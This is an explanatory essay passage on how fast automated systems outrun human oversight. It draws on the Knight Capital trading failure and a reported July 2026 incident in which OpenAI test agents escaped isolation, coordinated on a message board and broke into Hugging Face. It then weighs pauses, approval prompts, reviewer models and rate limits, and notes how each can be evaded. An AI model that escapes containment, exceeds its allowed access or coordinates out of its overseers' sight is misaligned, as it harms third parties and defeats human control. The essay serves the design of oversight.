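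The Knight Capital case of August 1, 2012 shows what can happen without an automatic stop. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure, and the firm settled without admitting or denying the findings. A technician at Knight, a large stockbroker, failed to copy new order-routing code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server split customers' orders into smaller ones but no longer counted how many had gone through, so it kept sending more.

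The server had received only 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes, those orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to stop it:

- Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and employees generally did not read them.
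- Senior employees saw large positions building up when the market opened, but could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen relied on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The overseers were therefore working from stale observations too.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in bought and sold positions. If these grew at an even pace, they passed the limit in under a second.
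- While the orders were still going out, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then ran the old code as well, which made the problem worse.

Knight noticed the problem quickly that morning, but spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system stayed connected to the market. The SEC concluded that Knight's engineers had needed clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. They could have disconnected it before they understood the fault. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

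### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it intended to be isolated. Agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except for the date of the first message, which comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

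| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test and decide that they need not stop the test. |
| July 5 | A second alert. Staff find a serious breach and take the affected system offline the same day. |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume. |
| July 8 | The first agent posts on the message board that the others later use. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
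| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| July 19 | A third alert at OpenAI, about activity in its own systems. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and begins to contain them. |

Attribution came nine days after the attack started and seven days after it ended. The agents went from a foothold on one machine to control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

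METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board. By July 13, they had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. About 700 of the 1,200 agents later took part in the attack.

The attack went on for about two days, so an overseer with a five-minute reaction time could have stopped most of it, even with agents this fast. Nobody at OpenAI was reacting because nobody there knew about the attack. In the formula, $T$ includes the time to notice, which made up almost all of $T$ here.

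Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several early warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communication in early July. The tests therefore restarted two days after the second alert, before the people in charge understood the tests they had paused.

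People are also slow to understand such an incident afterwards. A reader who spent 10 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages would need about 24 working days. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they describe the agents as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 of computing credits.

### Building the pause back in

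Engineers can partly restore turn-taking by making the agent wait, making its environment wait, or delaying when an action takes effect, but each kind of pause has a drawback.

*Trading halts* stop everyone at once, including people with a good reason to trade at that moment, and software can trigger them within a second. The right length is hard to set in advance. A committee that advised regulators after the Flash Crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds gave buyers time to return to the market, but people would need longer to read and judge a news report. A halt in one market also leaves the others open, and on May 6 the disruption spread from futures to other markets within minutes.

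*Approval prompts* make the agent wait until a person agrees to its next action. They change the overseer's default action from "the agent continues" to "nothing happens", but they also make the person the slowest part of the system. An agent that acts every 2 seconds takes 1,800 actions in an hour of its own working time. If 5% of them need approval and each prompt takes 20 seconds, the person spends half an hour on 90 prompts. Ten such agents would give the person five hours of reading for every hour that each one works.

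Clicking "approve" takes a second, so an overloaded person is tempted to do it without reading. The prompt then delays the agent without providing a real check, while the record still shows that a human approved each action. People easily ignore routine messages, even ones that name the fault, as Knight's 97 unread e-mails show. An approval can also go stale. If the user takes ten minutes to approve the $189 ticket, the price may have changed by the time the agent buys it. It is safer for the user to approve a condition, such as any price up to $200, and for the software to check it at the moment of purchase.

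A second model can reduce the number of prompts by reading them first. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model examines actions that need special permission and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records of the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. These tests are weak evidence about future incidents, because the company was testing its own product on an incident it already understood. A reviewer that looks at single actions may also miss a harmful series of steps that each look ordinary. OpenAI similarly notes that agents can combine several weaknesses in a computer system into one attack, which is hard to see when people assess each weakness separately. Its plan includes monitoring the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions.

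*Rate limits* cap the number of actions in a given period, which reduces the number in the formula. At one action a minute, an agent can take 5 actions during a five-minute review, and 1,000 agents can take 5,000. A shared limit of 100 actions in any five minutes would hold the total at 100, however many agents there are. Honest work slows down by the same amount. A count of actions is also a poor measure of harm, since one command can delete a database. Limits on money or data, such as Knight's $2 million limit, often track harm more closely, but they work only if software enforces them. A limit per account fails if agents can open more accounts. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

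An agent that *locks* a file before reading it can reason without the file changing, because nobody else can edit it until the agent releases the lock. This prevents the check-then-act error, but a model that reasons for ten minutes also keeps others from editing the file for ten minutes. Two agents can block each other permanently if each holds a file that the other needs. A time limit on the lock solves that problem, but the file may then change if the limit runs out while the agent is still reasoning. Agents also cannot lock things they don't control, such as someone else's web page.

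A less restrictive method lets everyone work at once and checks for conflicts at the end. The agent notes the file's version number when it reads the file, and the system accepts its change only if the number is still the same. Otherwise the agent starts again. This protects the file from changes based on an old version, but slow agents may rarely finish. Suppose other people change a file at random times, once every two minutes on average. An agent that needs one minute succeeds on 61% of its attempts, so it needs fewer than two on average. An agent that needs ten minutes succeeds on 0.7% and would need about 150.

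*Reversible transactions* delay the moment when an action becomes final. A database can collect a group of changes and then apply all of them or none. An e-mail program can hold a message for 30 seconds so that the sender can still cancel it. If the hold lasts longer than the review, a reviewer has a chance to catch a mistake before it does harm. However, every action then takes at least as long as the hold, including urgent ones. Undoing an action later is less reliable, because others may already have acted on it. A company can replace a stolen password, as Hugging Face did, but it cannot take back data that an intruder has already read.

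### Work that waits, and fast defenders

Much office and coding work stays the same until the agent acts. A report that nobody else is editing doesn't change overnight. A coding agent with a private copy of the repository can make 150 or 150,000 edits without changing anything outside that copy. The danger is then in the review before the merge, because someone has to read whatever the agent produced.

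The check-then-act error is also a smaller risk when the gap between the check and the action is short. In the Slack tasks that Lilienthal and Hong timed, the gap lasted 1.7 seconds. If colleagues change the relevant item 20 times in an eight-hour day, the chance that a change falls within one such gap is about 1 in 850. That risk may be acceptable for booking a meeting room but not for making a payment, and it rises in proportion to the time the agent spends reasoning.

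The agents in the July incident were also not typical of deployed ones, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. In a test it built afterwards, the models were less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. This is again a preliminary result from the company itself. Among 1,000 agents, at least one may still show even a rare tendency.

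Speed helps defenders too. The five-second halt in 2010 worked because no person had to decide to trigger it. OpenAI has used its own models to search its infrastructure for weaknesses, and it advises other organizations to continuously test their own systems with attacks by agents, to find new gaps before an intruder does. People can also act quickly once they know what to look for. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used to communicate.

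A fast defence still needs the right information. In 2012, one part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the part that was sending new orders. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its router with those that had entered it. A program could have made that comparison in the time between one order and the next.
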